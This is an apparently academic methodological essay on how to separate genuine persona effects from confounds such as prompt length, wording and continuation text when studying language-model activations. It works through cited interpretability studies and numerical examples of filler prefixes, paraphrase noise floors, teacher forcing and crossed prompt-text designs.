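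Researchers can also compare only answers of similar length. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) addressed a similar problem with lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, which tends to fall as a text gets longer because words recur. The study compared texts within bands of similar length and, separately, removed the longest tenth of texts from each source. Lexical diversity still helped to tell human from machine writing. Persona studies can use length bands only if the personas' answers overlap in length, so the method fails if every pirate answer is shorter than every economist answer.

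Researchers can also identify the features that respond to length. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the longest tenth of human-written texts with the shortest tenth in each of several domains. It took the ten features that differed most in each domain and kept those that appeared on every domain's list. Doing this with many answers from a single persona would give a list of length-sensitive features. If the same features separate the pirate from the economist, length is a likely cause.

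Reading features at a fixed position, such as the tenth token of each answer, makes pooling unnecessary. This fixes the distance from the start of the answer but not from the start of the input. The pirate's tenth token is at position 43 and the economist's is at position 23, so the prompts must also be the same length. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) resets the position count for each chunk of text and blocks attention between chunks. That would remove the effect of prompt length, but it would also remove the speaker effect, because the persona reaches the answer only through attention.

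### Personas in longer inputs

A fixed persona line may also have less influence in a longer input. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) tested this on model outputs in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They sampled answers to a prompt with and without a line such as "Act as a comedian", and scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Their effect size is the difference between the distribution of scores for pairs of answers to the original prompt and the distribution for pairs with one answer from each condition. They repeated the test for eight personas as they lengthened the input from 100 to 900 tokens.

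At 800 and 900 tokens, none of the eight personas had a statistically significant effect. The comedian's effect size fell from 0.41 at 200 tokens to 0.17 at 900. But the decline was uneven across personas and lengths. At 100-token steps from 100 to 700, the number of personas with significant effects was 2, 5, 4, 2, 2, 5 and 2. "Act as a medical practitioner" had its largest effect, 0.45, at 600 tokens, after staying between 0.16 and 0.23 at shorter lengths. With 72 tests at the 5% level, three or four would be significant by chance even if no persona had an effect. The audit is reasonable evidence that persona effects become harder to detect in long inputs, but not that they shrink steadily. It also varied the length of the input rather than the persona line, so it does not show the effect of a longer persona description.

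Attention offers one possible explanation. The weights that a head gives to all earlier tokens add up to 1. If *s_i* is the score for the match between token *i*'s key and the query, that token's weight can be written as

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_k)}$$

The denominator sums over all the tokens, including token *i* itself, so every added token makes it larger. If a persona line contributes 20 to the denominator and each other token contributes 1, the line receives 17% of the attention when there are 100 other tokens and 2% when there are 900.

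Added text does not always compete so strongly. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asked for the code. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the added text was statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. The content of a longer persona prompt may therefore matter more than its length. For example, a biography of Captain Morrow would compete more with a question about tariffs if it mentioned his views on customs duties than if it mentioned his parrot.

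However, a model's activations may change even when its output does not. In Liu's experiments, the same model's attention to the relevant statement could fall by about half before its answers got noticeably worse. A researcher reading activations could find a difference throughout that range.

### A persona against no persona

When one input has a persona prompt and the other has none, any effect of the persona's content is mixed with the effect of the extra text. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, gives a behavioural example. GPT-4.1 played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. The labels were swapped, so "Defect" named the cooperative move. Without a persona, the model chose the option labelled "Cooperate" in 0 of 40 decisions, so it always took the move with the lower payoff. Putting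 any one of 16 persona sentences before the same text reversed this choice. Each sentence gave a name, an age, an occupation and traits such as patient or competitive.

Since personas with opposite traits had the same effect, the cause may be something they share, such as the instruction to be a person or the presence of any sentence at that point. Nakajima did not test a meaningless prefix with the same length, punctuation and position, and so says the cause remains open. A planned follow-up includes one.

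In a repeated version of the game from the same study, with no persona in the prompt, rewording and moving one sentence about the chance of another round raised cooperation from 0 of 40 decisions to 37 of 40, so ordinary prompt changes can evidently have effects this large. But in a set of 640 one-round games, which are closer to the case with the swapped labels, changes in wording made almost no difference on average.

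The same ambiguity would affect a study of internals. A feature that is active under all 16 personas and inactive without one might represent having a character, or only that the task no longer comes first in the prompt. Some chat formats also insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none, so the condition without a persona may still contain a system prompt.

### Building a filler prefix

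A filler prefix separates these explanations. Let *x* be one fixed answer, *P* the persona prompt, *F* the filler and ∅ no prefix. Then

$$a(P,x)-a(\varnothing,x)=\big[a(P,x)-a(F,x)\big]+\big[a(F,x)-a(\varnothing,x)\big]$$

The difference in a feature's average activation between a persona prompt and no prompt is the effect of adding filler text plus the effect of replacing that filler with the persona. If a feature averages 6 with the persona, 5 with filler and 2 with neither, adding filler accounts for 3 of the 4 points of difference, so three quarters of the apparent persona effect comes from having text in front.

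The filler should have as many tokens as the persona prompt, counted with the model's own tokenizer, because texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. It should occupy the same place in the chat format, have the same punctuation and line breaks, and not address the model or describe a speaker. It could consist of plain statements. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added sentences such as "The sky is blue" to each item in a task. This raised the average length from about 136 to 326 tokens, and success rates stayed broadly similar.

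One can compare two personas at equal prompt length by padding the shorter prompt. Padding after "You are an economist" moves the persona further from the question, but padding before it does not. Running both versions shows whether the placement affects the feature differences.

No filler is fully neutral, because the model computes keys and values for it as for any other text. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted long rows of symbols between the system prompt and a question. In the first layer, later tokens attended less to the original text. The symbols also added nearly the same vector to each token's attention output, because their values are almost identical. Unrelated sentences have more varied values, so they shifted the output in directions that carry meaning.

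The kind of filler may also affect answers. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% without filler, 75.0% with slashes and 69.6% with question marks. These scores are weaker evidence than the attention measurements because the scores with filler differ from the score without it by just 13 or 14 problems, and Shi and colleagues reported results for the best-performing length of each symbol.

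Whitespace is a risky filler. In Liu's test of Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and function words from inputs consistently lowered performance, which suggests that models use such tokens to carry context.

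Hiding the filler from attention while still counting its positions does not help either. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid 30,000 tokens this way, found that performance fell by at least 7.9%, and attributed the drop to length itself. Liu found that hiding 32,000 tokens of filler in a retrieval task lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Liu attributes this loss to the jump in position that hidden tokens create, which did not occur in training.

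A row of slashes is an unusual filler for a system prompt, and the model may treat it as a sign of a damaged file or a test. Ordinary sentences look more natural but introduce a topic and perhaps an implied author, and a neutral persona adds even more content of this kind. Using several unrelated fillers is safer because it shows how much a feature varies among them. If the feature's activity changes as much between slashes and sentences about the sky as it does between a filler and the pirate prompt, the difference between the pirate prompt and any single filler is not evidence of a persona effect.

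## Matching the prompts: one-word changes, paraphrases and neutral personas

A filler prefix can make two inputs equally long, but the persona prompts still differ in wording. Researchers can reduce this difference with matched prompts, which are alike in length, wording and format except for who the speaker is. The strictest version changes a single token. If that is too restrictive, researchers can reword each prompt several times and see which results persist, or compare each persona with a neutral one.

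### Changing one word

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, by Poonia and Jain, uses prompts of the form "You are a good student", with 16 different one-token adjectives in place of "good". Llama 3.2 1B then answers 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Every input ends with "The best answer is", so the next token is the answer's letter, and the model has not yet written anything that could differ between personas. This design removes the text effect and differences in prompt length and genre.

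A one-word change also leaves very little difference in behaviour to explain. When the persona was a student described with a negative adjective, such as "dull", the model gave the correct letter a probability 0.0027 lower on average than when the adjective was positive. That is about a quarter of a percentage point, though it is statistically clear because there were so many questions. Poonia and Jain drew no firm conclusion about adjectives of race and colour.

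To find where in the network the adjective has its effect, they used patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They ran a question under two personas and copied the output of one component from the first run into the second. They then measured

$$\Delta = (\ell_c' - \ell_c) - (\bar\ell' - \bar\ell)$$

Here ℓ_c is the logit of the correct letter (the score the model converts into a probability), and ℓ̄ is the average logit of the four letters. The prime marks values from the patched run. Subtracting the change in the average credits components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong letters.

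In all ten pairs of personas, the small per-token networks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention blocks in layers 9 to 11 had larger effects than the other components. In the first of these per-token networks, patching the adjective's token alone had almost the same effect as patching every token. The effect of patching that token soon fell to almost nothing in later layers. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers turn the adjective into a richer representation, which the middle attention blocks then use to shape the answer.

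Even with a one-word change, the two runs start with different vectors at the swapped word. The layers just after the input are therefore bound to differ there, and copying their output from one run into the other largely restores the old word. Changing "good" to "bad" in a sentence about the weather might well point to the same early layers. The result shows the route by which one word affects the answer, but not whether personas have a separate route. Swapping the same adjectives in a sentence about somebody else, such as "The last user was a good student", would help answer that question.

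The pairs are also less closely matched than the design suggests. The template chooses between "a" and "an", so some pairs differ in the article too, and comparisons with the default persona replace "assistant" with "student". Only five of the ten pairs differ in exactly one word. These are seven of the ten, with the number of questions that the model got right under one persona only:

| First and second persona | Words that differ | Right only under the first | Right only under the second |
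|---|---|---|---|
| good student, sharp student | 1 | 71 | 72 |
| good student, bad student | 1 | 272 | 245 |
| dumb student, bad student | 1 | 237 | 255 |
| White student, Black student | 1 | 188 | 157 |
| Indian student, Brown student | 2 | 203 | 203 |
| helpful assistant, White student | 2 | 300 | 246 |
| helpful assistant, Asian student | 3 | 262 | 227 |

Poonia and Jain patched only the questions in the third column, because the correct letter is a clear target there. These questions make up at most 2.1% of the test, and the model was presumably nearly undecided on them. Selecting them also determines the direction of the result in advance. The model chooses the correct answer in the first run but not in the second, so copying anything that carries this difference into the second run will tend to push the model towards the correct answer. The same patch would tend to push it away from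 the correct answer on the questions in the last column.

This undermines one of their conclusions. Patching from "helpful assistant" into "Asian student" made correct answers more likely, which they take as a sign that the patched components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But they left out the 227 questions that the model got right only as the Asian student. Over the whole test, the model gave just 35 fewer correct answers with that persona, a difference of 0.25%. The selection matters less for their finding about where the effect is located, since it should favour all layers alike. They could avoid the problem by patching every question on which two personas disagree and counting any move towards the first persona's answer as positive.

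The table also gives a rough check on whether the adjective's meaning matters. Replacing "good" with "sharp" changed whether the model was right on 143 questions, while replacing "good" with "bad" changed this on 517, which is consistent with an effect of meaning. But replacing "dumb" with "bad" changed it on 492, even though those two words also describe similar students.

One-word swaps are only possible for personas that a single token can express. "You are a pirate" and "You are a banker" may qualify, depending on the tokenizer, but "You are an economist" also changes the article, and a biography takes many words. The effect of a swap can also depend on the sentence around it. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since updated with newer models, shows this by adding "only" before the lower price when a model chooses between a cheap, slow flight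 and a fast, expensive one. Mohammadi combined ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", into 1,024 wordings of the question and inserted "only" into each. In the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, the word made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 wordings, less likely in 429 and neither in 248. A persona study that swaps one word in one sentence could have a similar problem, and repeating the swap in several sentences would reveal it.

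### Rewording the instruction

Danilov and colleagues did roughly the reverse in their study of the default Assistant, the janitor, the teacher, the robot and the dog. They kept the words that identify the persona and changed the instruction around them. They started with 100 everyday messages and rewrote each to express each of 25 emotions toward each of three targets (the model, the user's own situation and a third person), which gave 7,500 messages per speaker. They also made 5,000 requests for stories.

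Two thirds of the prompts are about the user or a third person, and these are identical for every speaker. The rest differ between speakers. For example, a user thanks the Assistant for advice about a broken luggage handle, but thanks the janitor for help finding a rare album.

They recorded features in layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. Besides the formatting tokens and each "I" in the reply, they used each "you" in the user's message. To stay in the study, a feature had to pass these filters:

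1. It was active in at least 40% of samples at a formatting token, or at least 60% at a pronoun.
2. It was not about equally common in all six categories, namely the Assistant, the four personas and the stories.
3. If they had recorded it at a formatting token, it remained active in at least 40% of samples after a rewording. For personas, "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as". For stories, the request became "Tell a story" or, in a harder test, the opening of a story for the model to continue.
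4. Steering with it changed the output consistently, in the judgement of another language model.

The four filters cut 11,755 features to 108 at layer 9, 31,357 to 225 at layer 17, and 26,364 to 196 at layer 22. Fewer than 1% survived at each layer, but these totals combine the effects of all four filters, so they don't measure how many features depended on wording.

The harder story test separated two features that otherwise look alike. This is the share of samples in which each was active on at least one token:

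| Feature | Assistant | Teacher | Other three personas | Requested stories | Continued stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4360 | 7.7% | 98.3% | 90.8–100% | 100% | 20.5% |
| 133 | 4.3% | 45.0% | 97.5–100% | 100% | 100% |

Both features would appear to mark storytelling if the study had used only requested stories. Feature 4360 is usually absent when the model continues a story that nobody asked for, so Danilov and colleagues link it to the user's request for a narrative. Feature 133 stays active over long stretches of character speech with or without a request. Strengthening it makes the prose more literary, and suppressing it brings back the Assistant's usual manner. Like feature 4360, about 60% of the features found only in stories survived the new request but not the continuation test.

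The personas had no equally hard test. "Respond as a dog named Poppy" still contains the word "dog", so a feature that detects mentions of dogs would pass. One of the few features specific to Poppy at layer 9 is labelled "dog". A closer equivalent of the continuation test would drop the instruction and show the model a conversation in which it has already replied as a dog.

The Assistant samples have no system prompt, and Danilov and colleagues did not run a length-matched filler prompt as a control. For feature 133, other results partly make up for the missing control. The teacher persona has a system prompt, as the other personas do, yet the feature is active in fewer than half of its samples. The feature is also active in as many as 23% of the Assistant's samples when the user expresses stress, even without a system prompt. A system prompt therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary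 to activate it. It is harder to rule out this confound for feature 4360, which is active in nearly all samples with a persona instruction or a story request and so could respond to any instruction to play or invent something.

The 40% threshold is based on a guess about the feature dictionary. Dictionaries often split one property among several features, each active in only some of the relevant samples. Danilov and colleagues assumed 2.5 features per property, which gives 1/2.5, or 40%. They had no measurement for this dictionary, and measurements on others range from about 1.5 to 3, so a threshold anywhere from 33% to 67% would be as defensible. A feature can also pass the rewording test when its activity falls from 100% of samples to 41%. The main patterns reappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but that replication used the same thresholds.

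The second filter affects the main conclusion more directly. It uses the normalised entropy of a feature's activity, which is usually defined as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \log p_i$$

where *p_i* is the share of samples in category *i* in which the feature is active, divided by the sum of those shares over all six categories. *H* is 1 when the feature is equally common everywhere, and the filter removes any feature above 0.95. Take a feature that is active in every sample from the Assistant and the four personas. By this formula, it survives only if it is active in fewer than about 17% of stories. If it were active in half of them, it would be gone before anyone compared the settings.

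After filtering, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas at the three layers but only 1, 7 and 4 with stories. Some contrast like this was likely, because the filter removes features common to all three settings. The Assistant and the personas do share features that stories lack, but the counts can't show how much of the model's processing those features make up.

The steering filter is lenient. When Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of them passed. None of these random directions made a character behave like the Assistant, but some of the selected features did. How a feature changes behavior is therefore better evidence than whether it passes the filter.

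### Several versions of one persona

Rewording one persona several times can also provide a noise floor. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) did this for the outputs of seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 162 personas, such as "lawyer" and "person of atheism belief". As a control, they used 30 versions of "a helpful assistant", 29 of which GPT-4 had written. The tests covered knowledge, social bias, attitudes, ratings of offensive tweets and refusals to answer.

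Results varied more across the personas than across the 30 control versions throughout. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 39 percentage points apart, while the control versions stayed close to the result with no persona. Some of this difference is expected, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of prompts, and there were 162 personas but only 30 control versions. By standard deviation, which is a fairer measure, GPT-4's refusal rates varied more than the control in only four of the 12 categories of personas, such as political figures and ideologies. Refusal rates for one of the Mistral models varied more than the control in all 12.

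A significant difference between the results of two persona prompts is weak evidence of a speaker effect, since two wordings of one persona often differ significantly too. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested seven attitudes in seven models. The personas differed significantly in 44 of the 49 combinations, and paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" differed significantly in 35.

The noise floor may also depend on the persona. Assistant training has presumably made the model unusually stable as a helpful assistant, and other personas could be more sensitive to wording. Gemma 7B, for example, refused 28.7% of requests as a "black person" but 3.0% as an "african-american person". That is a large gap for such similar descriptions, even though the terms are not exact synonyms. A comparison of a pirate with an economist should therefore include several wordings of each persona.

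For activations, let *D*(*P*, *E*) be the average dissimilarity between a pirate prompt and an economist prompt, for example one minus the Jaccard overlap of their features. Let *D*(*P*, *P′*) and *D*(*E*, *E′*) be the averages between two versions of the pirate and two versions of the economist. The part of the difference that exceeds the noise floor is

$$D(P,E) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(P,P') + D(E,E')\big]$$

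Suppose the dissimilarity is 0.50 between the two personas, 0.40 between paraphrases of the pirate prompt and 0.20 between paraphrases of the economist prompt. The average within a persona is 0.30, so the excess between personas is 0.20. A researcher who had paraphrased only the economist prompt would subtract 0.20 instead and get an excess of 0.30, which is 50% too high.

Paraphrasing each persona prompt does not control for whatever all its versions share, such as nautical words if every pirate prompt has them. It also multiplies the number of runs, and the number of versions needed depends on the statistical power required. Paraphrases can also differ slightly in meaning, as "fruitful facilitator" in the paper's title does from "helpful assistant". These differences add noise, which can hide a real difference between personas.

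### Neutral personas

A neutral description can have a large effect of its own, so comparing each persona with a neutral one may not avoid the need to match personas with each other. In one version of Mohammadi's flight question, the cheaper flight costs $200 and takes five hours, and the other costs $350 and takes two. Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915 when it had no system prompt, and 0.562 with "You are a consumer." in the system prompt, even though that sentence mentions no tastes or income. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the model, so they contain no sampling error.

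The effect is about as large as that of a change in layout. Adding five blank lines after the question, with no persona, lowered the same probability to 0.593. Such shifts are better compared in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which don't compress differences near 0 and 1. The consumer sentence lowered the log-odds by 2.1 and the blank lines lowered them by 2.0. A prompt that described a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices raised them by about 13. A bare persona may therefore have no more effect than a few blank lines, though one with relevant content can have a much larger effect than formatting.

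Mohammadi also estimated how much each word contributes to the answer by adding the words to the prompt in many different orders and averaging the change in log-odds each one produced. The consumer sentence accounted for about 1% of the total contribution. Within the question, the share from prices and travel times rose from 21% to 34%. The persona seems to have acted mainly by changing how the model responded to the other words. If the same is true of activations, the effects of a neutral persona would appear mostly on the task's tokens.

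Some studies call a prompt neutral when it describes the opposite style. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds a direction for humour by comparing pairs of system prompts. The humorous prompt instructs the model to use jokes, puns and playful language, while the neutral one instructs it to be straightforward and serious and to avoid humour. Similarly, the neutral counterpart of a passionate assistant has a calm, restrained tone, and the neutral counterpart of a "Loser" assistant is optimistic yet realistic.

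Pairs of prompts that ask for a serious or a humorous assistant are well matched in form, since both name an assistant and give instructions about style. But the direction from serious to humorous would reflect a feature for solemn prose as much as one for jokes. Suppose a feature averages 8 under the humorous prompt, 3 with no style instruction and 1 under the serious prompt. The pair differs by 7, but 2 of those points come from the serious prompt lowering the feature. Adding a condition with no style instruction would show this, though that prompt would need filler to match the others in length.

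Directions computed from paired prompts may also depend on the particular pairs used. Malik and ElSherief cite earlier work in which such directions remained tied to their source data and failed on new domains or prompt formats. Researchers should therefore check that a direction from one set of prompts also separates the same personas in prompts with a different format.

### Rewriting everything the model reads

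The controls so far reword the persona prompt or the question. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, rewrote a whole dataset to test whether features for personality traits would still respond to those traits. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the five traits that personality psychologists most often use: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. The model read short first-person statements expressing these traits, without persona prompts.

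For each trait, another language model wrote 500 pairs of statements. Both statements in a pair begin with the same situation, such as a friend who needs reassurance after a break-up. One then describes how a person high in the trait reacts, and the other how a person low in it reacts. The shared opening controls for topic much better than comparing unrelated texts would.

Zhang and colleagues counted the statements in which each feature was active at least once. They kept a feature as a candidate if its counts for high and low statements differed by at least 80 and it was active in at least 20% of one kind. From the candidates they selected one feature per trait, after checking that steering with it changed the model's answers in the expected direction. They then had the same language model rewrite all the pairs with different vocabulary and syntax. These are the results for the selected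 features:

| Trait | Original: high, low | Difference | Rewritten: high, low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202, 45 | 157 | 224, 64 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 347, 31 | 316 | 349, 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429, 110 | 319 | 446, 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322, 48 | 274 | 252, 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234, 102 | 132 | 208, 113 | 95 |

All five features stayed above the threshold of 80, which is good evidence that some features do not depend on the exact wording. Agreeableness and conscientiousness lost none of their difference, but neuroticism lost 45% and openness 28%. Part of the original difference for those last two traits evidently came from particular words or constructions.

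Even a complete rewrite uses words related to those in the original. The original statement about the break-up has "warm, empathetic support" and "kindness and hope" where the rewritten one has "gentle, understanding encouragement" and "compassion and optimism". The agreeableness feature is often most active on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion". A feature that detects the general vocabulary of kindness would pass this test as easily as one that represents an agreeable person.

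A rewrite can leave function words unchanged too. In the same pair, the agreeable reaction begins with "so I" and the disagreeable one with "but I", both before and after the rewrite. If the pattern is common in the dataset, a feature that responds to "but" would also look robust.

The conscientiousness feature is harder to explain away. In the statements that express the trait, 86% of its strongest activations fall on full stops. Careless characters' statements also end in full stops, but the feature was active in only 31 of those, so it isn't responding to full stops alone. More likely, it draws on something the model has gathered from the preceding clause. That could be the trait or a looser property, such as talk of plans and deadlines.

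The test is also much easier to pass than the one Ma and colleagues used for reasoning features, in which a language model searched repeatedly for texts that a feature would misclassify. The rewriting model in the trait study made only one attempt and was not told to look for exceptions. A harder test would use statements that contain a trait's vocabulary without expressing the trait, such as those of a speaker who mocks other people's compassion.

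## Holding the continuation fixed while the persona changes

Matched prompts control what the model processes before it answers, but a pirate persona and an economist persona will still produce different answers. The researcher can remove this difference by feeding the model the same text after each persona prompt, instead of letting it generate its own. This is called teacher forcing. Any difference in the activations on that text must then come from what precedes it.

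### The procedure

1. Write two matched persona prompts, *P* and *E*, and choose a question and a continuation *x*.
2. Run the model on *P*, the question and *x*, and record the activations at every token of *x*. Do the same with *E* in place of *P*.
3. Check that *x* consists of the same tokens in both runs. A tokenizer can merge the start of *x* with the end of whatever precedes it, so identical text doesn't guarantee identical tokens.
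4. Pair the tokens by their place in *x*, the first with the first and so on.
5. Subtract the activations within each pair, and average the differences over the tokens of *x*.
6. Repeat with many questions and continuations, and average the results.

For *N* texts, where text *i* has *n_i* tokens and *h_t* is the activation at its token *t*, the result is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\big[h_t(P,x_i)-h_t(E,x_i)\big]$$

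Averaging within each text before averaging across texts keeps long texts from counting more than short ones. The per-token differences are also worth keeping, because a feature that is 2 higher under the pirate prompt on half of the tokens and 2 lower on the rest has an average difference of 0.

To compare features, researchers should apply the dictionary to each activation before subtracting, because the dictionary sets any score below a feature's threshold to 0. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and scores 6 under one prompt and 4 under the other. Its values are then 6 and 0, which differ by 6. If researchers instead applied the dictionary to the difference between the two activations, the feature would score about 2, below the threshold, and would seem unaffected.

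Nadaf used this procedure to compare reckless with cautious speakers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and confirmed with a checksum that the tokens were the same in both runs. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of the difference between the speakers. The overlap between two such sets is 1 if they span the same space and about 0.0008 if they are random. Sets from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, so the description of the speaker had a similar effect on answers about unrelated subjects.

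Nadaf also extracted directions from prompts that differed in style or topic. The style directions overlapped even more across areas, at 0.80. Fixing the text therefore doesn't keep style out of the speaker effect, because a prompt that describes a formal speaker changes the activations even on identical words. But the persona directions shared by all four areas overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.18, and with the topic directions by 0.10. Most of the difference between the reckless and the cautious speaker evidently didn't come from the kinds of style Nadaf tested.

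### Crossing the prompts with the texts

Because the speaker effect can depend on the text, the crossed design uses both personas' answers to the same questions, and the model processes each answer under both prompts. Suppose a feature has these averages:

| | Pirate's text | Economist's text |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate's prompt | 10 | 3 |
| Economist's prompt | 9 | 2 |

The naive comparison measures the feature at 10 on the pirate's text under the pirate prompt and 2 on the economist's text under the economist prompt, a difference of 8. Changing only the prompt changes the feature by 1, both on the pirate's text (10 − 9) and on the economist's (3 − 2). Changing only the text changes it by 7 under either prompt. So 1 of the 8 points comes from the speaker and 7 come from the text.

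Now suppose that the pirate's text after the economist's prompt gives 4 instead of 9. The naive difference is still 8, because it doesn't use that value. But the speaker effect is now 6 on the pirate's text and 1 on the economist's, and the text effect is 7 under the pirate's prompt and 2 under the economist's. One can average each pair to get a speaker effect of 3.5 and a text effect of 4.5, which still add up to 8, but the averages hide how much the two cases differ. The interaction measures that:

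$$I = [a(P,p)-a(E,p)]-[a(P,e)-a(E,e)] = 6-1 = 5$$

As before, *p* and *e* are the pirate's and the economist's texts. The interaction *I* was 0 in the first example. Here it is 5, which means that the effect of the prompt depends heavily on the text. The feature is strong only when the pirate prompt is paired with the pirate's text. It might represent the character speaking in its own style, or it might respond to any text that suits its prompt. In either case there is no single speaker effect, so a study should report all four averages.

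The interaction also equals the sum of the two matched averages minus the sum of the two mismatched ones: (10 + 2) − (4 + 3) = 5. A feature that responds to mismatch therefore has a negative interaction. Suppose its value is 2 whenever text and prompt belong together and 5 whenever they don't. A study would measure a speaker effect of −3 if it used only the pirate's text and +3 if it used only the economist's, even though the feature responds only to mismatch and not to either persona.

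### When the text surprises one persona

Features of this kind are a realistic worry because the activations carry information about how unexpected the text is. A token's surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it just before it appeared. If "Arr" has a probability of 0.3 after the pirate's prompt and 0.00001 after the economist's, its surprise is 1.2 in the first run and 11.5 in the second.

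Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write text under eight persona prompts and then process each text under all eight. They measured entropy, the average surprise of the next token under the model's predictions. Entropy was lowest when the text followed the prompt that had produced it, especially when that prompt was the default Assistant. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern. They also found directions in the activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Steering towards high surprise made the model's next-token predictions less certain, so these directions affect later processing.

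A few unexpected words can also have a lasting effect. When someone asks an assistant model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model tends to settle on one food before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey started the answer with "Haggis is". Entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. They found similar results in all eight domains they tried, including sports and philosophers.

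One remedy is to take the text from a third source, as Nadaf did with answers written under a neutral prompt. But a neutral answer is presumably closer to what a cautious speaker would write than to what a reckless one would, so the model could still assign it a lower probability under the reckless prompt than under the cautious one.

Text from another model wouldn't favour either persona in this way, but it creates a different problem. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced a model's own replies in a conversation with another model's replies in the same format. The directions that tracked surprise and entropy became almost orthogonal to the ones that tracked them in the model's own replies. A study that uses such text therefore compares the personas in a state that neither is normally in when it answers a user. The problem may be worse in large models, because the gap in entropy between a model's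 own text and other models' text was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion.

Another remedy is to choose texts that are about equally probable under both prompts. For a text of *n* tokens, the average gap in log-probability is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p(x_t \mid P, x_{<t})-\log p(x_t \mid E, x_{<t})\big]$$

where *x*_{<*t*} stands for the question and the part of the text before token *t*. If a text averages −1.2 per token after the pirate's prompt and −1.3 after the economist's, the gap is 0.1 and the text is usable. If it averages −0.9 and −2.4, the gap is 1.5 and the researcher would drop it. An average can conceal a few very surprising tokens, so it is safer to look at the gaps at single tokens as well.

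However, a persona prompt works by changing which words are probable, so texts that are equally probable under both prompts may be those on which the personas hardly differ. A study that keeps only these texts could understate the speaker effect. It can instead keep all the texts and fit a line to the speaker difference as a function of the gap *g*. If a feature differs by 3 on texts with a gap of 1.5 and by 2 on texts with a gap of 0.5, the line predicts a difference of 1.5 where the gap is zero. This estimate depends on the relation being linear, and it needs some texts with gaps near zero.

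Equal probability doesn't remove every sign that the text came from elsewhere. In another experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the model whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer. They could reverse its verdict by overwriting what attention had stored at the tokens of the user's request, which changed whether the model's apparent intention fitted the answer. The part of this change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. The model therefore compared its intention with the text without relying on surprise. But the prompt had told it to look for supplied text, and it made the comparison only when giving its verdict, so this mechanism may not matter in ordinary runs.

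### What a fixed text can hide

Holding the text fixed can also make two personas look more alike than they are. The residual stream at the word "tariff" starts from the same vector in both runs, and much of what the layers add depends on that word and its neighbours. Suppose the two activations are 10*c* + *p* and 10*c* + *q*, where 10*c* comes from the shared text, *p* and *q* come from the personas, and *c*, *p* and *q* are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of the activations is 100/101, or about 0.99, although that of *p* and *q* is 0. If *p* and *q* were exact opposites, the activations would still have a similarity of about 0.98.

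*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a study of rhyme, has an example of such a difference in a real model. Jacopin compared pairs of poems that were identical for three lines except for the last word of the third. At the line break after that word, the cosine similarity between the two activations was never below about 0.925, yet the activations contained information about which word had come before.

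The Jaccard overlap has the same weakness. If 36 of the 40 features active at a token depend only on the text, the overlap is at least 36/44, or about 0.82, even if the other four differ between personas.

Subtracting the average activation over many personas at each token removes the part the personas share. With only two personas, the two remainders are always exact opposites, so their cosine similarity is −1 regardless of the data. In that case it is better to compare the length of the difference between the two activations with the noise floor from paraphrases of each prompt.

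A long continuation can also outweigh the persona prompt. Pirate talk is evidence of a pirate, so the prompt's effect may shrink as the text goes on. Plotting the difference between personas by token position would show this. A short, plain answer such as "I would say yes" probably leaves the prompt more influence than a page of dialect does.

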